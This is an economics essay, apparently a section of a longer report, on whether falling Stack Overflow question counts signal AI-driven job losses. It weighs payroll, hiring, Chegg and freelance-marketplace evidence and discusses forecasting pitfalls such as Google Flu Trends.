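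DG Trésor, the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, describes the same two opposing effects. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still use AI only modestly. It also warns that some employers cite AI to hide other reasons for layoffs, so company announcements are poor evidence.

Some official data would fit a low elasticity. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming had begun to fall over the previous two years in both the United States and France, while the industry's value added was rising. But firms that had hired too many people in 2021 could also have raised output for a while without replacing those who left.

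### When the tool also does the task

The argument for treating the question count as a warning about jobs is that helping with a task and doing it take similar abilities. An AI system that can explain why a program fails has most of what it needs to fix the program. In 2023 programmers still had to copy the fix into their code and test it, but by September 2026 coding agents were starting more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub. On this view, the early fall in basic questions showed which work agents would be able to do two or three years later.

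*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. An answer on Stack Overflow is codified almost by definition, because a stranger has to be able to use it from the text alone. If AI replaces codified knowledge first, junior workers are at greater risk because they have had less time to acquire tacit knowledge.

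In US payroll data, entry-level jobs grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. The first pattern is weak evidence because it loses statistical significance once Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation.

The argument also holds only if a job consists of the things people used to ask about. Neha Sharma, whose work on novel questions was discussed earlier, told Knowledge at Wharton that the space left for people is "where problems haven't been solved before". The same article quotes Aditya Agarwal, a former chief technology officer of Dropbox, who expects that "we will never ever write code by hand again". Both could be right without many programmers losing their jobs, if employers still need people to decide what to build and to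 take responsibility for the result.

### Questions beside developer jobs

Programming is the best field for testing whether fewer questions mean fewer jobs, because both have a long record. Vacancies began to fall before the steep drop in questions, which started in December 2022. On the job site Indeed, US advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 at more than twice their pre-pandemic level, and they had been falling for months when ChatGPT appeared. By early 2025 they were about 35% below their February 2020 level. Programming employment turned down around 2024, according to Insee's indicators.

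The number of questions therefore fell before employment but after job advertisements. Advertisements would have given an earlier warning, and they measure demand for paid work directly. The question count could still add information if interest rates caused the first fall in advertisements and AI caused the later fall in employment, but the order of events cannot establish that.

Official employment trends differ by occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.5 million software developers in May 2022 and about 1.65 million in May 2024, while weekly posts on Stack Overflow halved. Its estimates combine three years of survey data, so they would be slow to show a downturn. The bureau separately counts computer programmers, a much smaller group who mainly write code to somebody else's design. According to a Washington Post analysis of the monthly household survey, the number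 of programmers fell by more than a quarter in the two years to early 2025, while the number of developers barely changed.

One would expect that contrast if AI were replacing only the code-writing part of the job. But the programmer category had been shrinking for decades, employers may simply have changed job titles, and the household survey reaches few people in such a small occupation.

Pay changed much less than the question count. Median pay for US software developers rose 4.6%, from $127,260 in May 2022 to $133,080 in May 2024, while consumer prices rose by about 7.5%. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, although the difference later narrowed. They suggest that firms may have hired fewer of the lowest-paid engineers, which would increase average pay even if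 nobody received a raise.

### Interest rates and over-hiring

Three developments that preceded ChatGPT could help explain the fall in vacancies. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for technology companies to finance growth. Many of these companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A change in US tax law also stopped firms, starting in 2022, from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they incurred it.

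Interest rates explain the later years less well. Rates stabilized and then fell, yet the employment gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs kept widening until at least June 2026. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's past sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate of the relative fall for the most exposed young workers went from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. They acknowledge that this measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

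To test whether over-hiring explained the gap, they removed technology firms, and separately all computer occupations, and found similar gaps among the remaining young workers. This is good evidence that the gap extends beyond the technology slump, but we can learn little from it about programmers, because the test excludes most of them. Over-hiring and higher interest rates remain plausible explanations for much of the fall in hiring of programmers, the one profession whose questions disappeared from Stack Overflow.

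### Young workers in US payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll provider ADP. They tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

| Change, November 2022 to June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
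| Ages 22–25, three less exposed groups | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

The widely reported gap of 19% comes from the first two rows. Employment of young people was 0.89 times its earlier level in exposed jobs and 1.10 times in less exposed jobs, and 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81. A little under half of the gap reflects growth in the less exposed jobs. Over the same months, the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about 98%, far more than employment fell even in the group where it fell most.

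The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers also left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this decline was at least as large in exposed occupations as elsewhere. AI could therefore reduce the number of junior jobs by slowing hiring, without layoffs, and newcomers would be affected before people who already have jobs.

The best evidence that AI contributed comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how often users handed tasks over. The relationship weakened steadily with age. More collaborative use was not associated with falling employment, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. The early data covered only Claude's consumer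 app, whose users may use AI differently from their employers, but later data that included business use gave similar results.

Critics objected to the study as soon as its first version appeared (Fortune, 2026), and some of their points still apply to the revision. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, so part of the later fall was a return to normal. Young workers in exposed jobs have seen a relative decline of about 30 percentage points since mid-2020. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took these workers below their 2018–2019 position.

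The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the fall for the most exposed young workers relative to the least exposed shrank from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The smaller figure is better if something else hurt young graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing what graduates learned at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

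The gap is also much smaller in the government's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell 2.2 points behind that in the least exposed, a difference within the margin of error. The comparable gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points. ADP's clients are larger than typical US firms, and the main sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. The national gap is probably well below 19%.

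Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But SIEPR dates these effects from 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

### France, Canada and Denmark

Hiring in France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can easily do or assist with the tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

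But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. A fall in hiring can overstate job losses when people stay longer in their jobs, because fewer positions become vacant, though it still affects graduates looking for a first job.

The main objection in France is that employers might hire fewer juniors into jobs that can be done from home simply because it is hard to train someone who is not in the office. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) instead links a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations to the fact that such jobs are also easier to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for remote work reduced their US estimate only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles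 and job advertisements, found that the same adjustment weakened the link with AI considerably. The two teams used different data, and neither result settles the question for France.

Firms' expectations do not suggest a general fall in employment. In a survey of euro area firms, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This does not show that AI creates jobs, because successful firms may both adopt AI early and hire more people.

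Hiring of young people also fell in Canada, but not in a pattern that points to AI. A Statistics Canada study, described in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that it fell both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs with little exposure, which suggests a common cause. In the US payroll data, hiring rates also fell in both kinds of job, with an additional fall for young people in the exposed ones. A small additional fall of that kind in Canada could be hard to detect during a general slump.

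*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. It compared workers who adopted chatbots with those who did not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. It found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, which happens to match the faster-answers column in the first table.

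The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss some effects, since AI can change employment at firms that have not adopted it, for example through competition. The earnings of people who already have jobs also don't show how many newcomers firms decided not to hire. The Danish result is therefore compatible with the American one, because chatbots could have saved existing workers a little time without affecting their pay, and later tools could have reduced the demand for beginners.

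### Salaries by programming language

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues noted earlier research suggesting that AI affects high-wage jobs most, and checked whether better-paid programming languages had lost more posts on Stack Overflow. They compared the median salary that US developers reported for each language in Stack Overflow's 2022 survey with the change in that language's weekly posts after ChatGPT's release, and found no clear relationship.

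The result doesn't support the idea that AI replaced only help with simple, low-paid programming, in which case the languages with low salaries should have lost the most posts. It also doesn't support the opposite idea, that the best-paid programmers turned to AI first. But most programmers use several languages, so salary differences between languages are an imprecise measure of what their work is worth.

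The comparison cannot show whether a fall in posts leads to a fall in pay, because the salaries date from before ChatGPT. A test would need data on how pay changed afterward. Suppose programmers in each of two languages earned $120,000 in 2022, and posts about the languages later fell by 60% and 10%. If pay then dropped to $100,000 for the first and rose to $130,000 for the second, platform activity would be closely related to the market for programmers, but a chart based on 2022 salaries would not show that relationship.

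Researchers could easily repeat the comparison using changes in pay or vacancies for each programming language, because job advertisements usually name the languages required. But demand for AI products would complicate the results. Python lost an unusually large number of posts because chatbots are good at it, and it is also the main language for building AI systems. Employers may have wanted more Python programmers in the same months that those programmers stopped asking questions in public.

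### Chegg, where the answer was the product

Chegg, a US company that helps students with homework, is a closer match to Stack Overflow than any software firm. Students pay a monthly subscription to use a library of worked solutions and submit new questions. Freelance experts, many of them in India, write the answers. Students are paying for those answers, so when one asks ChatGPT instead, someone loses paid work.

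| Year | Subscribers | Revenue | Staff cuts the company announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.2 million | $767 million | – |
| 2023 | 7.7 million | $716 million | 4% |
| 2024 | 6.6 million | $618 million | 23% in June, 21% in November |

In May 2023 Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that student interest in ChatGPT had risen sharply since March and was slowing the growth in new customers. The share price fell by almost half in a day. In 2025 the decline sped up, and third-quarter revenue was $78 million, 43% less than a year earlier. Chegg cut another 22% of its staff in May and 45% in October. The four rounds of cuts from June 2024 removed about 1,400 jobs from a workforce of roughly 1,900.

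Chegg's explanation changed over time. In February 2025 it sued Google, arguing that AI summaries in search results kept students from reaching its site, and in October it blamed both AI and the loss of visitors from Google. The lawsuit gave Chegg a reason to stress the lost Google traffic. Chegg was also struggling before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021, its shares lost about half their value in a day after it reported that fewer students than expected had enrolled in college, and its revenue was already slightly lower in 2022 than in 2021. A fall in enrolment might explain why Chegg stopped growing, but it hardly explains the loss of nearly half the remaining revenue in a single year.

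The staff cuts are an incomplete measure of worker substitution because they cover only the company's employees, who built the website, sold subscriptions and managed the business. The experts whose answers ChatGPT replaced were mostly contractors, who could lose their income without being counted in any layoff announcement.

Chegg also shows how slowly job losses can follow a fall in questions, even in a favourable case. In 2023, questions on Stack Overflow fell by 41%, while Chegg lost 6% of its subscribers and 7% of its revenue. Chegg's large staff cuts began 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Subscribers may keep paying for a while after they stop asking questions, and students had to learn that they could trust chatbots with their coursework.

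### Freelance marketplaces

On freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, clients advertise small jobs and freelancers bid for them. A client who needs a product description or a short script can easily try a chatbot first. There is no employment contract to delay the effect on hiring, and the advertisements leave a record, much as questions do on Stack Overflow.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied about 1.4 million job posts on a large marketplace from July 2021 to July 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare writing, software and engineering jobs, which they considered prone to automation, with more manual jobs such as video editing. After ChatGPT's release, posts for the automation-prone jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for the manual ones. The fall was about 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering.

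The jobs that remained were slightly more complex and had somewhat larger budgets, and more freelancers competed for each one. This resembles the shift toward harder questions on Stack Overflow. The two declines were also similar in size and timing, with posts on Stack Overflow falling by an average of 15% relative to other sites in the first six months. Because both fell at the same time, the question count would have given no warning of the fall in freelance work.

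The main weakness is the comparison group. If AI made video editing cheaper and clients ordered more of it, the gap would widen even with no loss of software jobs. Job posts also don't measure hiring. Clients often advertise a job and hire nobody, and those who were least serious about hiring may have been the first to try ChatGPT.

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) tracked individual freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations, mainly writing, won about 2% fewer jobs a month than those in other occupations and earned 5.2% less. Earnings fell more than the number of jobs, so those who still found work earned roughly 3% less per job. A good record did not protect freelancers, and the best seem to have lost somewhat more than the rest.

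The 2% fall in jobs won and the 21% fall in jobs advertised are not directly comparable, because the studies cover different marketplaces, occupations and comparison groups. The loss of earnings is the better measure of worker substitution, because it reflects money that clients stopped paying. But it is measured relative to comparison occupations, so part of it could come from gains in those occupations.

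Later work shows that AI both reduces and creates freelance work. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than three million job posts by the skills they required. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% relative to the earlier trend, with the largest drops in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24%, and demand for people to build chatbots nearly tripled. Demand for beginners generally fell, even in some fields where total demand was growing.

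These marketplaces handle a small and unusual part of paid work. Employers hire staff to do many connected tasks, to remember how things work and to be there when something breaks. A firm that stops buying 500-word articles from freelancers may still need the editor who ordered them.

### When platform decline and job loss go together

The clearest losses of paid work are in jobs where people sell answers or something close to them. Chegg's experts sold answers, and freelance copywriters sell short texts that clients can read and judge at once. In both cases, source substitution is also worker substitution, because asking an AI tool replaces a purchase. But someone who asks an AI tool instead of posting on Stack Overflow replaces a volunteer's unpaid answer and keeps her own salary.

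For an employee's job to disappear, an AI system must do enough of her tasks, with little enough checking, that her employer could manage with fewer hours of work. Demand for the cheaper product must also not grow so much that the employer still needs those hours. For example, if AI saves hours for a team that maintains one finished product for a fixed group of customers, the manager has a good reason not to replace the next person who leaves.

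Lost work becomes visible sooner among freelancers than among employees. Clients can stop ordering from freelancers within weeks, while firms tend to adjust by hiring fewer beginners, which takes years to show in total employment. A fall in questions is therefore most informative about short, self-contained jobs bought one at a time. It is less informative about entry-level hiring, where interest rates and education can produce similar patterns, and least informative about experienced employees, whose numbers in occupations exposed to AI have so far held up.

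## Forecasting from platform data

To forecast paid work from the question count, an economist would need to show that the count changes before employment does, that its relation to employment stays roughly the same over time, and that this relation holds in data not used to find it. The economist would also need to show that forecasts that include the count are more accurate than forecasts from simpler information, such as the recent trend in employment.

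The evidence on whether questions fall before work does is mixed. In programming, the steep fall in questions came before the fall in employment but after the fall in job advertisements. Work on freelance marketplaces fell at the same time as questions. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that AI-exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT's release, and *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that the relationship between AI exposure and hiring in Britain was already changing by then. The collapse in questions began in December 2022, too late to give early warning of either change.

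The question count does worse on stability. Questions declined slowly from 2016 to 2022, a period that ended with heavy hiring by technology companies, and began to fall steeply while the number of US software developers was still rising. A model fitted to the years before programming employment began to fall would have predicted more programmers as questions declined.

Nobody has tested the other two requirements. Only one collapse on this scale has occurred, in one profession, so the pattern can't be checked against a second case. Job advertisements are the obvious simpler predictor, and they began to fall earlier.

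### The closest attempt

Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, tested a related idea. They measured how much people on Reddit and in the news discussed the use of language models in each of 13 groups of occupations. They then checked whether changes in that discussion came before changes in job advertisements, net hiring, time in a job and time between jobs. The core of the method is this equation:

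outcome this month = a + b × outcome in earlier months + c × discussion in earlier months + error

If c differs from zero, past discussion helps predict the outcome better than the outcome's own history does alone. Economists call this Granger causality, although it concerns prediction rather than cause. Cao and colleagues also fitted the equation to ten months of data at a time, forecast one or three months ahead, and compared the errors with those of a model that left out discussion.

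They conclude that discussion predicts changes in the job market one to seven months ahead. Discussion on Reddit predicted advertisements for computing jobs five months later.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The main analysis covers only 25 months, and at a lag of seven months the equation has 15 coefficients. Thirteen occupation groups, two sources, four outcomes and seven possible lags give 728 combinations to test, and about 36 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The results for education also conflict, with advertisements responding after about seven months in one part of the paper and within one month in another.

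Cao and colleagues did well to start in June 2022, after the sharpest turn in job advertisements, and to test forecasts on later months. But they studied rising discussion of AI rather than falling requests for help. No published study appears to have tested whether falling question counts predict employment.

### A test across occupations

A better test would compare many occupations that have their own forums, with one observation for each:

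later employment change = a + b × earlier question decline + c × industry cycle + d × AI exposure + error

The question decline might cover 2023 and 2024, and the employment change 2025 and 2026. If b is negative, occupations whose forums shrank most later had lower employment growth than their industry and exposure to AI would predict. The industry term is needed because, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns, a fall in demand for exposed work may come from a general downturn. Without the exposure term, the question decline could just be a proxy for how much of the work AI can do, which researchers can already estimate without forum data.

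The economist would then fit the equation to, say, 15 of 20 occupations, predict employment in the other five, and repeat this with different groups of five. The question count is useful only if these predictions are more accurate than those of the same equation without it.

Twenty occupations would still be very few, since even with no controls, a correlation across them has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The controls also overlap. *Nine Raters, One Index* found a correlation of 0.82 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work across British occupations. A correlation that strong makes the estimated effect of each about 1.75 times as uncertain as if the two were unrelated.

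### Which fields have usable forums

Computing has the best supply of platform data. Besides Stack Overflow, the Stack Exchange network has sites for people who run servers and databases. Statistics has Cross Validated, and mathematics has two sites. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted about 3.5 million posts on one and 300,000 on the other up to June 2023. Many people who ask questions on the larger site are probably students, so it represents a field of study better than an occupation. Site sizes vary widely, from 1,600 posts to about two million among the 156 sites in *The Size Conundrum* in 2017.

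Platform data is harder to use for law and accounting. Reddit has busy communities for legal and tax advice, but many of the people asking questions want help with their own problems and do not work in the field. A fall in their questions would show a change in what potential clients do, which may affect lawyers' jobs, but not in the same way as in programming. Accountants also talk to each other on Reddit, but discussing pay or working hours is not a task that AI could take over.

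Reddit could supply enough occupations for the test. *AI as a threat?* (2025) collected posts from 72 forums for particular professions, from actuaries to firefighters. But conversation on Reddit has held up while question sites collapsed, so there may be little decline to measure. Office clerks and customer-service staff lack a usable forum because their questions mostly concern their own employer's procedures, so they ask a supervisor.

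The usable forums therefore mostly serve computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 3.4% of US employment (Yin and Ogut, *Who Uses AI?*, 2026). A relationship found on these forums might not hold for the rest of the workforce.

### When most forums collapse anyway

Even an indicator that rarely misses a job loss can be weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 occupations will lose jobs, and that forums collapse in 90% of those occupations and in 70% of the others.

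| Occupations | Forum collapses | Forum survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will lose jobs | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Will not lose jobs | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Of the 76 occupations whose forums collapse, 27 will lose jobs. Learning of a collapse therefore raises the probability of job losses from 30% to only about 36%. Learning that a forum has survived is more informative, because it lowers the probability to 12.5%.

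The 70% is the weak point, because people can abandon a forum and keep their jobs. A forum collapse would make job losses more likely than not only if fewer than 39% of the occupations that keep their jobs also had one. Nobody knows that figure, but activity on the Cooking and Travel sites fell by about 40% from its 2020 peak, which suggests that forums can shrink a lot for reasons largely unrelated to jobs.

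### The precedent of Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was an earlier attempt to use online activity to produce estimates before official statistics came out. People with flu search for symptoms and remedies, so Google used searches to estimate the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the same figure later, based on doctors' reports. According to The Conference Board's *Google Flu Trends’ Failure Shows Good Data > Big Data* (2014), the model used 45 search terms, and a best-selling book praised it as more timely than government statistics.

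Google chose the search terms for its flu model from 50 million candidates because they best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms fit only by coincidence. Google had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which rise and fall with flu cases because the basketball season runs through the winter. The model then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

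After Google updated the model, it began to overestimate flu levels. In February 2013, Nature reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 analysis in Science, found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. A simple projection from older CDC figures had an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the two cut the error to about half of Google's.

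Several of these faults could also affect the question count. Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting further searches, which probably changed how often people searched for flu. Stack Overflow has changed its rules on AI-written text and on which questions it accepts. Poleg lists the 2023 strike and the AI policy as breaks in his monthly series. News coverage may distort both measures, since reports of an epidemic lead healthy people to search, and reports of a dying website may discourage people from posting.

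Choosing the indicator after the event is also a problem. Google searched through millions of terms for the ones that fit. Nobody searched through websites that way, but people singled out Stack Overflow after posting there had collapsed and paid less attention to Reddit, where posting held up.

Stack Overflow's question count is easier to reproduce than Google Flu Trends, because anyone can rerun the query, while Google never published its 45 search terms. The CDC's regular flu figures exposed Google's error, but no agency counts the jobs that AI has replaced, so a wrong forecast based on Stack Overflow could go unnoticed for years.

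### Coverage that drifts

The OECD's AI data site, OECD.AI, counts Stack Overflow questions and answers about AI and assigns them to countries using the location in a user's profile or, failing that, the ending of the email address. According to its *Stack Overflow Methodological note*, this worked for only about 25% of posts as of June 2022, and the share was falling. If it fell from 25% to 20%, a country's count would drop by a fifth even if its programmers posted as much as before and the method stayed the same.

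OECD.AI uses a list of more than 60 tags to identify posts about AI. The list includes older tools such as Theano and Caffe but has no tag for large language models. Kim and colleagues found that "large-language-model" was among the ten fastest-growing tags after ChatGPT's release. A count based on the OECD's list could therefore show interest in AI falling when programmers were only moving to a newer kind of AI.

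A total taken from the whole archive can hide drift. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (Ghimire and Gupta, 2026) uses 36 million posts through 2024 to identify which languages developers combine. This is a reasonable use of an archive, but most of those posts predate ChatGPT, so the totals would barely change even if all posting stopped.

### A count with little room left to fall

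The question count also has a floor effect, meaning it is already so low that it can hardly fall further. If all 969 of September's questions disappeared, the loss would equal less than 1% of the November 2022 count. Meanwhile, AI keeps taking over more work. The number of pull requests started by coding agents on GitHub rose sixfold between March and September 2026, but Stack Overflow's monthly question count could fall by at most a few thousand over that period.

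Percentages only partly solve this. A fall from 969 questions to 485 would still be a halving, but two published figures for June 2026 differ by 629 questions, which is more than the 484 lost. The remaining questions may also come largely from people who would never ask a chatbot, in which case better AI would hardly reduce their number.

The mix of questions could stay informative for longer than their number, because shares can still change when the total is small. Han and colleagues graded only Python questions. If Python's share has held at a sixth, there were about 160 of these in September 2026. If 54% of them were advanced, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. Grading all 969 of that month's questions would reduce it to about 3 points, which is enough to detect a large monthly shift but not a small one.

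Topics are harder to follow. The ten rarest Python topics in the same study initially accounted for about 8% of questions. At that share, they would now receive about 13 questions a month in total.

The novelty of questions is another possible indicator. Knowledge at Wharton reports that novel questions, those with a new combination of tags, reached 40.9% of the total seven months after ChatGPT's release, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Kim and colleagues counted 6,503 tags that first appeared after the release. But several of their fastest-growing tags are for new versions of existing software, such as PHP 8.2, so this measure partly reflects when software is released. In *AI's Share of a Shrinking Question Market*, Poleg tracks the share of questions tagged "machine-learning", which has risen. That rise could reflect AI's popularity as a subject rather than its inability to answer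 questions about itself well.

Text-based measures also need care. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) tested whether answers on four technical Stack Exchange sites had become more alike since ChatGPT, compared with four sites on subjects such as history and travel. A common measure of similarity rose by 0.73 standard deviations more on the technical sites. But the measure also responds to length, and answers on the two largest technical sites had grown longer. After a correction for length, no increase remained. Questions on Stack Overflow have grown longer too, so length could also distort software ratings of their difficulty.

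### Rival indicators

Several other measures could give earlier or more direct evidence of AI substitution. Most of them depend on data that a private company controls.

| Indicator | Delay | Coverage | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question count | Days | Public questions on one site | Stack Overflow, with public access |
| Anthropic usage data | Six weeks or more | People and firms using Claude | Anthropic |
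| OpenAI usage data | Varies by release | Individual ChatGPT plans | OpenAI |
| Exposure scores | None, but many are fixed | Most occupations | Researchers, or AI companies if the scores use their logs |
| Job postings | Days to weeks | Jobs advertised online | Job sites and some statistics offices |
| Payroll records | About two months | Employees of client firms | Payroll companies |

Usage data come closest to showing task substitution, since they record what people ask AI to do. On 24 March, Anthropic (2026) published a report on conversations from 5 to 12 February. Anthropic has since moved from one-week samples to continuous sampling, but in mid-November its dashboard still listed 26 June as the last update. In October, OpenAI released downloadable data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries (*ChatGPT’s expanding world of work*, 2026). OpenAI's usage series cover individual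 plans (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026), so they leave out accounts that employers provide.

These data can drift in the same way as the question count. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that coding help had fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. Other uses may have grown faster, and programmers were moving to coding agents, so it is unlikely that they were giving up on AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's agent Codex has largely replaced business use of ChatGPT inside the company. In its June report, Anthropic acknowledged that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" how people use AI.

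Users of AI are also unlike the workforce. Yin and Ogut measure the difference for each occupation with a ratio:

representation = share of the platform's conversations ÷ share of employment

For computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio is about 9 in Claude's consumer data (32% ÷ 3.4%) and 15 in its business data. For food preparation it is about 0.08. Yin and Ogut used Claude conversations to score occupations by exposure to AI, then estimated the effect of exposure on US employment. In the earliest consumer data, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with a fall of 0.12 percentage points. In the latest data the fall was 0.22 points, although the employment figures were the same. In the business data, more exposure was associated with a rise. When they reweighted Claude's users to match the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93%.

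Other exposure scores rate what AI could do in each occupation, regardless of who uses it. They cover nearly the whole workforce, but a fixed score cannot show when jobs will change. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) instead uses a score for each firm's exposure to AI agents as of 26 September 2025 and relates it to growth in job advertisements over six months. At firms whose score was one standard deviation higher, advertisements grew about 1.6% less for sales and office jobs and 0.6% less for construction and maintenance jobs. Because software agents can do very little construction or maintenance work, the score may partly reflect weaker business at those firms.

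Job postings appear quickly, but the results depend on which employers use each site. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) analyzed 750 million Chinese advertisements and found that advertised work had become less exposed to AI since mid-2024. The level of exposure differed between job sites, but it fell on all three with stable coverage. An ordinary swing in demand would fit the pattern equally well, according to the paper. A data series can also end, as when Britain's statistics office stopped publishing its count of live advertisements after July 2025. It now counts only new ones.

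Anthropic has proposed its own workforce as a leading indicator. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that junior positions had become a smaller share of its technical hiring. These changes may show what heavy use of AI does inside a firm, but they are a poor guide to how soon other firms will follow, because few employers resemble a company that builds AI.

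Payroll records are slower than job postings, but they measure employment itself. A forecaster could start with both, as the simple flu projection started with CDC figures, and add the question count only if it made the forecasts more accurate.
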